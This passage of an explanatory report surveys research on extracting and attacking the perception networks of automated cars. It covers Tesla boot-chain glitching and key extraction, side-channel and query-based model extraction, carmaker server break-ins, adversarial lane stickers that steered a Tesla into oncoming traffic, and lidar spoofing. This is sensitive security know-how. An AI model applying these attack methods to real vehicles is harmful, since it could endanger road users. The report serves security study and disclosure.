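These were records of a crash, not weights, but a network's weights are also a file. Encrypting the file makes a copy useless unless it can be decrypted. But the car has to start and drive without getting permission from a server each time, so its computer must be able to decrypt the weights by itself, and whatever it needs to do so is somewhere inside the car.

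### Defeating the secure start-up of Tesla's Autopilot

A driving computer protects its keys partly by running only software that the manufacturer has approved. The first program it runs is stored in the chip and cannot be changed. This program checks the digital signature on the next one before starting it, and each later program does the same until the operating system is running. If every check works, an owner cannot install software that reads out the keys.

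The Berlin team broke this chain by physically tampering with the computer as it started, so that it accepted software Tesla had not signed. According to an abstract of their first talk, the Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), this gave them root privileges, meaning full control of the operating system. They could extract any code and user data from the computer, along with the unique key that identifies it to Tesla's servers.

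The team later examined the next generation of the computer, introduced in 2023. Tesla had changed some components and software, but Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new defences against this kind of attack, and much the same method worked. After the first talk, Halfacree noted in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* that Tesla had not responded publicly. *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (2025), a conference paper by the Berlin group, also deals with attacks of this type against a connected electric car.

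Full control of the operating system was not enough to read the network, because Tesla protects the weights separately. Kühnapfel and colleagues reconstructed the procedure:

1. The Autopilot's main processor downloads the weights from Tesla in encrypted form.
2. Tesla's server also sends the weight encryption key, itself encrypted and signed.
3. A separate safety processor verifies the signature and decrypts the key. The computer then encrypts it again, using a key that belongs to that particular chip, and stores it.
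4. When the network is needed, the safety processor loads the encrypted weights into protected memory, which belongs to the accelerator that runs the network, and decrypts them there.

The decrypted weights never leave this protected memory, so even someone with full control of the main processor sees only the encrypted file. The team concluded that the weight encryption key, on which this protection depends, does not stay secret.

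| Key | Purpose | The team's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the unit to Tesla's servers | Extractable |
| Storage key | Encrypts the computer's storage | Listed as extractable, with a question mark |
| Weight encryption key | Decrypts the network's weights | Extractable |
| The chip's root key and its own encryption key | Protect other keys inside the chip | "seem to be safe" |

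The weight encryption key sits decrypted in the safety processor's memory for a time. The team recommends storing keys in dedicated hardware slots wherever possible, so that the chip can use a key without exposing it to software.

Anyone who has both the encrypted file and the weight encryption key should be able to decrypt the weights on another computer, where Tesla's protected memory would not stop them. The study shows that an owner can get past the main protection, but the slides do not report that the team decrypted the weights this way or ran a copy of the network. An attacker would also have to work out how the decrypted weights fit together and how the car prepares its camera images.

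Kühnapfel and colleagues concluded that the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights". They also saw a benefit, because the same access lets outsiders look for privacy violations, investigate crashes and search for weaknesses, including inputs designed to fool the network. They expect this independent analysis to become harder as manufacturers improve their defences.

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so none of this directly shows that a Level 3 computer is vulnerable. But the methods target the computer's start-up and key handling, which do not depend on whether the driver has to watch the road. A Level 3 car from another maker may protect its keys better or worse, and outsiders cannot know until somebody tests it.

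### A chip that no update can repair

Tesla's own chips replaced hardware that was also open to attack. Tesla's Autopilot computers from 2016 and 2017 used Nvidia's Tegra X2, which Mercedes-Benz also used for infotainment. In 2021, researchers showed that physical tampering could bypass the chip's entire secure start-up. They said the technique had been known since the early 2000s, but vendors still seemed to forget to defend against it.

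Katze (2025), in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, found another weakness in the first program the chip runs. It affects every Tegra X2 and lets an attacker with physical access run software at the highest privilege level. The program is permanently fixed in the chip, so Nvidia and the carmakers cannot correct the weakness with an update, and only replacing the hardware removes it completely.

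Katze's project began with a Magic Leap headset that had become nearly useless when its maker shut down the activation servers. The headset used the same chip as Tesla's Autopilot hardware, and the finding worked there too. A carmaker that buys a widely used chip therefore depends on the security of every other product that contains it, since someone can develop an attack on a cheap gadget and then use it on a car.

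### Measuring the weights from outside

An attacker may be able to extract the network without defeating the start-up checks or finding any key. Every chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it is processing, a leak known as a side channel. Encrypting the stored weights does not prevent this leak, because the accelerator must calculate with the decrypted weights.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, applied this idea to graphics processors. Their attack exploits the way a chip adds up a weighted sum. It cannot add all the terms at once, so it goes through a series of partial sums:

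*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

If the attacker knows the input *x*ⱼ and the previous sum, the only unknown is the weight *w*ⱼ. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker can calculate the resulting partial sum and predict the signal's strength. One simple assumption is that the signal grows with the number of ones in the binary form of the sum.

For example, suppose the previous sum is 0 and the attacker records the chip with an input of 3 and then of 4. A weight of 5 would give 15 and 20, which are 1111 and 10100 in binary, so the number of ones would fall from four to two. A weight of 11 would give 33 and 44, or 100001 and 101100, so the number of ones would rise from two to three. In a real recording, noise from thousands of other operations hides such a small difference. The attacker therefore needs a vast number of recordings to identify the correct weight as the one whose predictions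 best match the measurements.

Guessing the weights one at a time keeps the search manageable. A 16-bit weight has about 35,000 plausible values, which a computer can check quickly, but guessing two weights together would mean more than a billion combinations.

Horvath and colleagues tested the method on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which developers use in products such as cameras and robots. The target was EfficientNet-B0, a published image-recognition network with about 5.3 million weights.

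| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Time to record the signals | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to line up the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The larger of these results covers less than 0.2% of the network. Horvath and colleagues write that they lacked the computing resources to extract all of it, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

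At five minutes of analysis per weight, a million weights would take one machine about 9.5 years. The work is easy to divide, though, so a thousand machines would finish in 3.5 days. For the 25 million weights of ResNet-50, the image network mentioned earlier, they would need about 87 days. That would be expensive, but possible for a competitor that would otherwise have to pay for the data and training.

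These figures probably make the attack look easier than it is, because they are calculated as if every layer were as easy to recover as the first. In the deeper layers, the Orin Nano combines four 8-bit weights in each partial sum, so the attacker has to consider about 4.3 billion combinations at a time instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues suggest choosing inputs that make three of the four terms zero, but say it is still unclear whether this works in deeper layers in practice. An error in an early layer could also cause errors in later ones, because the attacker has to calculate their inputs from the weights already recovered.

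The attack makes several other assumptions:

- The attacker knows the network's structure, including the number, type and size of its layers.
- They have a second, identical device on which to practise with weights of their own choosing.
- They can open the target, record it for days, and know which inputs it is processing. For 8-bit weights they may also have to choose the inputs.

An owner with a spare driving computer on a workbench could meet the second condition and perhaps the third. Driving computers add difficulties because they are larger and may run several networks at once, so other work could mask the signal. Horvath and colleagues did not test an automotive computer. They expect the approach to carry over to other hardware, but an attacker would first have to study in detail how each new chip, such as the accelerator Tesla designed itself, performs the calculation.

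Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access and information leakage. A carmaker can hardly prevent physical access by the customer who bought the car.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a later survey, takes the result as evidence that even commercial platforms whose code is secret are vulnerable. *Kraken* (2026) reports a more efficient version of the attack at close range. It also reports leakage from a desktop graphics card running a language model, detected from farther away, and notes that an attacker does not always need all the weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), however, argues that extracting weights from a chip's power consumption is harder than people think. Side-channel attacks were first developed to steal encryption keys, which are short, whereas a perception network has millions of weights. For now,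 an attacker who can obtain a decryption key by tampering with the computer has little reason to measure the weights one at a time.

### Recovering the network's structure

BarraCUDA works only if the attacker already knows the network's structure. Another side-channel attack, DeepTheft, infers that structure from a processor's power and frequency readings, according to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026). DeepTheft does not recover the weights.

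DeepTheft also needs a different kind of access, because its readings come from the computer's own sensors and a program running on the same processor can collect them without anyone opening the case. Computers need these readings to avoid overheating, and many systems let ordinary programs read at least some of them. Aaryan and Zhou warn that this could matter in cars where infotainment or update software shares a chip with the perception network. A malicious or compromised app might then gather some information about the network.

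That remains a hypothesis. The DeepTheft attack was on x86 processors, the type found in most PCs and servers, and Aaryan and Zhou consider it relevant to automated vehicles only by analogy. Their measurements on a workstation showed that programs without special privileges can distinguish between workloads. They list tests on real automotive computers as an open problem. The network's structure is worth less than its weights, but knowing it would remove one of the main obstacles to measuring them.

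### Breaking into the manufacturer's servers

Attacks on the hardware all require a car, a control unit or at least a program running on one. An attacker who got into the right server would need none of these, and recent cases show that carmakers' online systems can be poorly protected.

In *Hacking Two Automakers*, Shah and Curry (2026) described how they gained control of the servers that handle customer logins for two carmakers, which they did not name. They could then act as any customer whose account the affected systems managed. If the customer had a connected car, the researchers could see its location, lock and unlock the doors, and start and stop the engine. They tested the complete attack only on American accounts and vehicles. Both companies fixed the problem within about two hours of receiving the report.

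Some of the weaknesses were elementary. Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, reports that the login servers used a default administrator password. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, adds that one carmaker had left an internal tool reachable from the public internet. The researchers could use it to look up customers and activate features in cars, but not to control a vehicle remotely.

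A supplier can create the same kind of opening. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky presented an audit of another unnamed manufacturer. IT-Online reports that a flaw in a contractor's public application gave access to the telematics system that links the manufacturer to all its connected vehicles. An attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while a car was moving. McRae (2026), in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, cites research that traced more than a third of connected-car software vulnerabilities to external apps, websites and cloud services.

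None of these cases is known to have exposed a perception network's weights. The two carmakers' login servers gave the researchers roughly the same access as the owner's phone app, which does not need to read files from the driving computer. Manufacturers keep the weights on their development and update systems, and the cases do not show whether those systems are better protected than the login servers. A break-in there would be much more serious than extracting one unit's files, since it could reveal every version of the network and perhaps the training data.

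Intercepting an update would achieve less, at least with Tesla, which encrypts the weights before sending them. The board key that the Berlin team extracted might help an attacker impersonate one unit, but the slides do not describe any attempt to obtain weights from Tesla's servers that way.

An attacker could also break into the car's computers remotely and copy the files. *OVER-THE-AIR* describes remote attacks that Nie, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent carried out on Tesla's Model S and Model X in 2016 and 2017. They reached the Autopilot computer. On Tesla's newer computers, the weights are encrypted, so an intruder who took over the main processor this way would still need the key.

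## Can a network be copied by watching how it behaves?

An attacker who cannot read a network's weights directly or through a side channel may still be able to feed it inputs and record its outputs. Researchers have reconstructed small networks almost perfectly this way. No one has publicly reported doing so with a car's perception network, which is far larger and harder to query. An approximate copy needs less access, and one experiment used 25 seconds of data to copy a different part of a self-driving system, the filter that estimates the car's position.

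### Exact copies and stand-ins

An exact copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input. A stand-in is a separate network that the attacker trains on the original's outputs. It may agree with the original on most ordinary inputs even though its weights are completely different.

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a stand-in's fidelity and its task accuracy. Fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original's answers, including the mistakes, while task accuracy is how well it does the job. A competitor who wants a working product needs only task accuracy, but someone looking for the original's blind spots needs fidelity. If the original misses dark car transporters, a stand-in that detects them won't reveal that weakness.

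It is hard to train a copy whose answers closely match the original network's. Foerster and colleagues cite an experiment in which the imitator had all of the original's training data and settings, yet the best copy matched only 93.4% of the original's answers. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs produce different networks.

### How bends reveal weights

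Exact copying relies on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common choice for the fixed function in each unit of a network. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of straight pieces joined at bends. Each bend occurs where one unit switches on or off.

Consider a network with a single unit:

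*f*(*x*) = 3·max(0, 2*x* − 4).

The attacker knows the network has one ReLU unit, but not the numbers 3, 2 and −4. Inputs of 0 and 1 both give 0, while 3 and 4 give 6 and 12. The slope on the right is therefore 6, and extending that line down to zero puts the bend at *x* = 2. The bend and the slope determine the whole function.

A network's answers do not determine each weight. For example, 2·max(0, 3*x* − 6) and 6·max(0, *x* − 2) give the same answer for every *x*. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. This ambiguity does not hinder the attacker, since either version copies the network's behaviour exactly.

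When a network has several inputs, the attacker measures how much the slope changes along each one. For 3·max(0, 2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 4), crossing the bend changes the slope by 6 along *x*₁ and by 12 along *x*₂, so the unit's two weights are in the ratio 1 to 2.

The signs are harder to find. The functions 3·max(0, 2*x* − 4) and 3·max(0, 4 − 2*x*) both bend at *x* = 2, where the slope rises by 6, from 0 to 6 in the first and from −6 to 0 in the second. Once other units add their own slopes, the attacker can't easily tell which side of the bend the unit is active on. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of *n* units takes 2ⁿ attempts. Once the attacker has solved one layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the next layer the same way.

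### From raw outputs to labels alone

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this idea to copy a network with 100,480 parameters (weights and offsets) in under an hour, with about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. That network had only one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The largest network they copied with two hidden layers had 4,020 parameters.

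The attack relied on assumptions that favored the attacker, who knew the network's layout, could submit any numbers as inputs, and saw the raw output in 64-bit precision. The network also used only ReLU units.

Researchers used to consider finding the signs the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. A faster method for finding them appeared in 2024 and was tested on a network with eight hidden layers, but its developers assumed that the attacker already had the sizes of the weights. Foerster and colleagues combined the two steps and found that recovering the sizes now took up nearly all of the extraction time. For larger networks, finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total. Their improved attack extracted a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes.

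*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, describes another 2024 attack, which uses only the network's final label, such as "dog" or "car", instead of its raw outputs. The attacker finds an input at which the label flips, then follows the border between the two labels. The border consists of flat pieces and changes direction where a unit switches on or off, so its corners reveal some of the network's bends.

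The target had 935,370 parameters in four hidden layers and sorted small pictures into ten classes with 52% accuracy. The researchers reported extracting all of these parameters, but they did not carry out the whole attack from labels alone. They assumed a perfect copy of the earlier layers when attacking each new one, used the network's internals to calculate the border's direction, and left out the time needed to group the corners by unit. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that grouping the corners for the first layer of a network this size would have taken about 94 years on their computer. Their own method recovered that layer's weights, apart from scale and sign, in about six hours, though they too used the network's internals to find the corners.

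Depth also makes a network harder to copy, even when the attacker sees raw outputs. A unit that is switched off passes nothing on, so the attacker may have too few equations to determine the weights that depend on it. The attacker can also mistake bends from later layers for bends from the layer under attack. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found that earlier attacks had stalled at about the third layer for these reasons. They addressed both problems and extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, but each layer had only eight units.

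### The results of 2026

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that a single unit that is almost always on can block a label-only attack, because it hardly ever produces a bend. They recovered such units from their effect on later layers. In September 2026, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same team demonstrated the first complete label-only attack that used no inside information on trained networks with several hidden layers. They report that the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, or roughly 14,000 parameters.

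Other work moved closer to the networks that cars use. Many vision systems are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. They often include max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) explains that pooling hides many of the bends but also creates new ones where two values in a patch tie for largest. Chen and colleagues then extracted the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network, from labels alone. Bends at different positions gave information about the same weights, which made the extraction easier.

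The attacker may not need to know the network's layout either. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds to one patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this pattern of zeros to work out the size of the patch and how far it shifts from one unit to the next. They recovered the layout of every network they tested.

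Many newer vision networks use attention, which calculates how strongly each part of the input should influence the others. In January, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) described its results as a simplified case without immediate implications. By December, Zheng, Chen and Dong had extracted a complete block of a transformer, the standard network design based on attention (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 2026). The largest block they extracted had about 1.05 million parameters. The attack worked even when the block calculated in 16-bit precision, with errors below 1%, and on a version with smooth units instead of ReLUs.

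These results remove several of the 2020 assumptions, but no single attack removes them all. Zheng and colleagues used artificial blocks, fed them sequences of numbers they chose, and saw the raw output for the last item in each sequence. A real network stacks many blocks, and an attacker who controls only the camera image cannot choose what reaches the later blocks.

### What changes in a car

None of these researchers attacked a car's perception network. An owner with a driving computer on a workbench could replace the camera with a device that supplies artificial images, but exact methods locate bends using much finer steps than the 4,096 values of a 12-bit pixel allow. In a car, the image processor also alters the picture before the network receives it.

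The outputs are a bigger problem, because the car acts only on detections that its software has already filtered, fused and smoothed. If the network's score for a lorry changes from 0.81 to 0.93, the car may brake in the same way, so the attacker can't measure the slopes they need from its movements. Someone who controls the computer's main processor, as the Berlin team did on Tesla's, might be able to read the network's output directly. But, as with side channels, that much access may also be enough to get the key to the stored weights.

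Exact methods also require the same input to give the same output every time. Some perception networks keep information from earlier frames, so the attacker would have to reset the network before each query.

The number of queries also determines how long an attack would take. The table shows this time for some of the attacks at a typical camera's 30 images a second, if everything else worked.

| Target | What the attacker saw | Approximate parameters | Queries | Time at 30 a second |
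|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer (2020) | Raw output | 100,000 | 3 million | 27 hours |
| Transformer block (2026) | Raw output for the last item in each sequence | 1 million | Under 0.5 million | Under 5 hours |
| LeNet-5, convolutional layers (2026) | Label | 2,600 | 2.1 billion | 2.2 years |
| Four hidden layers (2026) | Label | 14,000 | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years |
| Six hidden layers (2026) | Label | 14,000 | 106 billion | 112 years |

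A computer on a workbench might accept images faster, and an attacker could buy several. But even ResNet-50 has well over a thousand times as many weights as the networks in the last two rows. Access to raw outputs matters more than hardware because it cuts the times from years to hours.

### TaskMaster and the localisation filter

The clearest demonstration on self-driving software is TaskMaster, an attack on the filter that works out where the car is. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Play the Imitation Game*, targeted a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with satellite and lidar measurements. In its simplest form, the correction is

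new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), with *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the uncertainty of the prediction and *R* that of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that the car is 100 metres along a road, a sensor measures 102 metres, and the new estimate is 100.5. The attacker can calculate that *K* is 0.25, so the filter treats the measurement as three times as uncertain as the prediction.

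The filter's equations are public, but its uncertainty settings are valuable. A developer of the filter in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, told Zhang and colleagues that a specialised team needed more than six months to tune it. TaskMaster runs its own filter on the same sensor data as the filter it is copying, compares their estimates, and adjusts its own settings to reduce the difference. It used 1,000 data points, or about 25 seconds of driving.

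Zhang and colleagues tested it on recorded drives with three levels of access. The table gives the typical difference between the copy's estimates and the original's.

| Attacker's access | Filter the researchers built | Baidu's Apollo filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the filter's inputs and outputs inside the car | 3–9 cm | 0.37–1.18 m |
| Reads the sensors and the steering, throttle and brake commands | 1–4 cm | 0.62–1.26 m |
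| Follows in another car (simulated by adding noise) | 0.6–5.7 m | 1.3–3.1 m |

The often-quoted centimetre accuracy therefore applies only to a filter whose structure the researchers knew completely. They think the Apollo copy was worse because the original has parts they could not reproduce. Apollo's filter is reportedly accurate to about 5 centimetres, so a copy that differs from it by a metre would need much more work before it could keep a car in its lane. The copy might still give a competitor a useful starting point.

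Even so, the filter was easier to copy than a perception network would be. Its settings formed tables with 252 entries, but known physical relationships reduced these to 13 unknown numbers. A thousand observations are plenty for estimating 13 numbers, especially when all of them affect the filter's output in ordinary driving. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate the filter with a general-purpose neural network instead of the known equations, but this did not work well. A perception network has no short public equation to fill in, and many of its millions of weights may matter only in scenes that the attacker never records.

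### Training a stand-in for a perception network

Training a stand-in avoids most of the obstacles to exact copying, because the attacker does not have to choose the inputs or find any bends. The attacker could record images from ordinary drives along with the objects that the car detects, and train a network of any design on the pairs. An hour at 30 frames a second yields 108,000 labelled images, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The attacker does not need the original training data either. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes attacks that use a substitute collection of images, and others that generate images and refine them using the original network's outputs.

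The attacker still needs access to the detections. Objects drawn on the dashboard display would give only rough labels, while data from inside the computer would be much better. Smoothing and fusion matter less here than in exact copying, but because of them the stand-in would partly imitate the radar, lidar and tracking software.

Even good labels do not guarantee that a copy will closely match the original. Biswas and colleagues combined partly recovered weights with training on the original's labels, and also used the original's internal values. For two networks that classify small pictures, the copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. Copies of much simpler networks agreed about 99% of the time or more.

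For a car, average agreement would be misleading in the same way as average accuracy. If the recordings contain few stationary lorries at night, the stand-in has little chance to learn how the original handles them, and the attacker has few examples to test it on. The stand-in may still be close enough to help someone design an attack, because the two networks don't have to agree everywhere for that.

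## What can an attacker do with a copied network?

A copied perception network lets an attacker work out in private which small change to a road scene would mislead the cars that use it. A copy can also help a competitor build its own network or independent researchers find faults. Nobody appears to have published work that used a copied network to attack a Level 3 system, but with so few Level 3 cars on the road, that is weak evidence that such an attack would fail. The closest experiments involved Level 2 cars and research vehicles, and several of the most effective attacks did not need a copy.

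### How weights help an attacker

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a network get it wrong. In a 2014 experiment, described in Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), an image network was 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda. The researchers then added noise too faint for a person to notice, and the network became 99.3% confident that the picture showed a gibbon.

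Such a small change can work because a network adds up a huge number of inputs. Suppose the score for "vehicle" were a weighted sum of a million pixel values between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel by 0.005, little more than one step on a 256-step brightness scale, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 5. If the network converts the score into a confidence with the usual S-shaped curve, the confidence can drop from 92% to 8%. Shifting the pixels at random would typically change the score by only about 0.005, because most of the shifts cancel out.

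A real network has many layers, so the attacker cannot read the best direction straight from the weights, but can calculate it with the same method that a training program uses to adjust the weights. Applied to the image, this method gives the gradient, which is how much the output changes for a small change in each pixel. One calculation produces the gradient for the whole image.

Without the weights, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and observing the output. An attack needs many such estimates. The camera image in the Tesla that Tencent's team studied has about 1.2 million pixels, and each trial on the car's computer took at least a second, so one estimate would take two weeks. The team also tried some faster methods but found them too slow.

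*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use the network's weights (white-box attacks) as more direct and efficient than attacks designed without them (black-box attacks). Ji and colleagues consider it inefficient and unreliable to design a black-box attack on a different network and hope that it also fools the target.

An attacker cannot adjust every pixel on a real road. A sticker or painted mark has to work as the car approaches, at changing distances and angles and in whatever light there is. With a copy of the network, the attacker can test designs against thousands of simulated views and discard the failures before trying any on a road. They can also run the copy on recorded drives to find ordinary scenes the network already gets wrong, such as an unusual trailer at dusk.

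An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the camera network can predict that network's output, but the car's response also depends on radar, lidar, tracking and planning. The copy becomes outdated once the manufacturer updates the network.

### Is an approximate copy good enough?

An attacker who has only a stand-in trained on the original's outputs can use the stand-in's gradient to make an adversarial example and hope that it transfers to the original. Engineers at the car supplier Bosch tried this on a pedestrian detector. In *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars*, Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues (2021) trained a stand-in on artificial images and the original's outputs for them. The stand-in scored 85.7%, compared with 96.1% for the original, on a measure of how well detections overlapped with the correct ones.

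The copy was imperfect but still good enough to attack the original. Noise designed on the copy fooled the original at a strength of 7%, compared with 5% for noise designed on the original itself. An attacker with the copy therefore needed somewhat stronger noise, but did not need the original's weights.

This is the most direct evidence here that copying a driving network helps an attacker, but it is weak. Lekkala and colleagues altered digital images, so they did not test whether the noise would still work when printed, exposed to weather or filmed by a moving camera. They do not report in their short paper how many images they tested. They were also developing a commercial product that protects networks against copying, so they had an interest in showing that the threat is real.

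### Small markings that misled a Tesla

Two studies came much closer to a real attack, and both used a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. In the first, Tencent's team took control of the Autopilot computer, fed altered images to its network and recorded the outputs. The second, *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), was by Jing, Tang and colleagues, some of whom were members of the same team.

Neither group used the network's weights. Tesla had compiled parts of the network in a private format, so Tencent Keen Security Lab treated all of it as a black box. Both groups could query the real network as often as they liked. They used search programs that start with random alterations, keep the ones that work best and vary them further.

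The Tencent team began with the automatic windscreen wipers, which relied on a camera and a network. A barely visible alteration raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen. The team then achieved the same effect physically by showing a pattern on a television screen in front of the car.

For the lane markings, the researchers first tried to make the network miss a real line. They succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack. Making the network detect a line that was not there was much easier. A few small stickers at a junction led the self-steering car into the lane for oncoming traffic.

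Jing and colleagues automated the search for such markings. Their program gave each candidate a score,

*S* = visibility of the false lane to the network / visibility of the marking in the image,

and looked for the highest value. It found a marking that worked in all five scenes they tried, though the scores were lower where the ground was dirty or other objects were in view. They then put a narrow sticker on a real road. At a crossroads, with the car travelling at just over 40 km/h and nobody touching the controls, it swerved 5.1 metres into the oncoming lane and continued there.

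Jing and colleagues attribute the result to oversensitivity. A network sensitive enough to detect worn and broken lane markings, as it should, may also mistake a sticker for a lane. The two studies show that the attack can work on that car, but neither gives a success rate over repeated drives.

### How cars on sale resisted borrowed attacks

An attacker with no access to the target network has to reuse an attack that worked on another network. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well this works on commercially sold cars. They used three published methods that use printed patches to hide a traffic sign from a camera, and designed the patches on two publicly available research networks.

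The researchers tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign type. Combining each pairing with three methods and two research networks gave 30 combinations.

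The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when it should have. The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations of car and altered sign and succeeded every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successful combinations involved STOP signs and the one car that recognised both kinds of sign.

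The methods' earlier results were a poor predictor of which would work. The table also gives a stricter measure, from a separate experiment on research networks, that counts an attack as successful only if the sign stays hidden throughout the car's approach.

| Method | Success on other networks, as first published | Combinations that worked on the cars | Sign hidden for the whole approach: network the attack was designed for | Sign hidden for the whole approach: average of six other networks |
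|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 6.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 45.1% | 12.4% |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 5.2% | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second and still remembered it a minute after the researchers hid it. They forgot it only after driving past its position. An attack can hide a sign from such a car only if it succeeds at every moment of the approach.

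Suppose the car's approach to a sign has five stretches, and a patch has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each, independently of the others. The chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is then 0.8⁵, or 33%. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, so with the same 80% chance per stretch, its chance of success would be 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.

The calculation is sound, but memory does not explain the pattern in the results. The vulnerable car remembered STOP signs, and the only car that did not remember them resisted all six attacks on it. Another explanation is that the patches were designed on research networks that differ too much from the carmakers' networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish the causes because they could not see inside the systems.

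### How much of the difference is due to access?

Access to the network may not be the only reason the Tesla researchers got a car to drive onto the wrong side of the road while the attacks tested by Wang and colleagues had a 7% success rate. The Tesla researchers worked on one car until they found an attack that succeeded, while Wang and colleagues tested a fixed set of attacks on four newer cars. The successful Tesla attack also added a false object, whereas the attacks on traffic signs tried to hide a real one.

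Hiding a real sign or lane line seems to be harder than creating a fake one, even with good access to the network. The Tencent team could query the network freely but could not hide a lane line discreetly. In the sign study's experiments on research networks, the SIB method hid a sign for the whole approach in 45.1% of cases when the researchers used the target network's weights. A fake sign made with the same method succeeded in 87.6% of cases with the weights, and in 64.2% on networks it was not designed for.

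Having the weights does not guarantee success either. In the table, two of the three methods did worse on the network they were designed for than on the other six. They were designed to fool the network in most images, not throughout an approach. An attacker with a copy could design for the whole approach from the start and test the result before using it.

An attacker could also use a copy to find out which attacks work. Most of the 30 combinations would have been useless to an attacker, but two worked every time, and someone with a good copy of that car's network might have identified them at home. The owner of such a car could also find them by driving it past printed signs in an empty car park. Compared with owning the car, a copy mainly saves time and lets the attacker try far more designs. None of these studies ran the same attack on the same car with and without a copy, which would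 be the best way to measure the advantage.

### Attacks that need no copy

The best argument that copying matters little is that an attacker can interfere with a sensor before its data reach any network. Lidar is an obvious target because an attacker can send it false laser pulses.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this against a moving car. The researchers rented a private test road, mounted a lidar on the car's roof and placed a laser device at the roadside that could track the car from 110 metres away. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the lidar maker's own detection software missed a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

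The result was less clear for a second lidar, which checks whether returning pulses match the ones it sent. A modified attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances above 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. At that closer range, the software detected the pedestrian 49% of the time even without an attack, so the attack made no visible difference.

The team also attacked a development vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a mock-up of a parked car and crashed into it. Autoware is not the software of a production car, and the roadside tests ran detection programs on their own, without a car's driving system.

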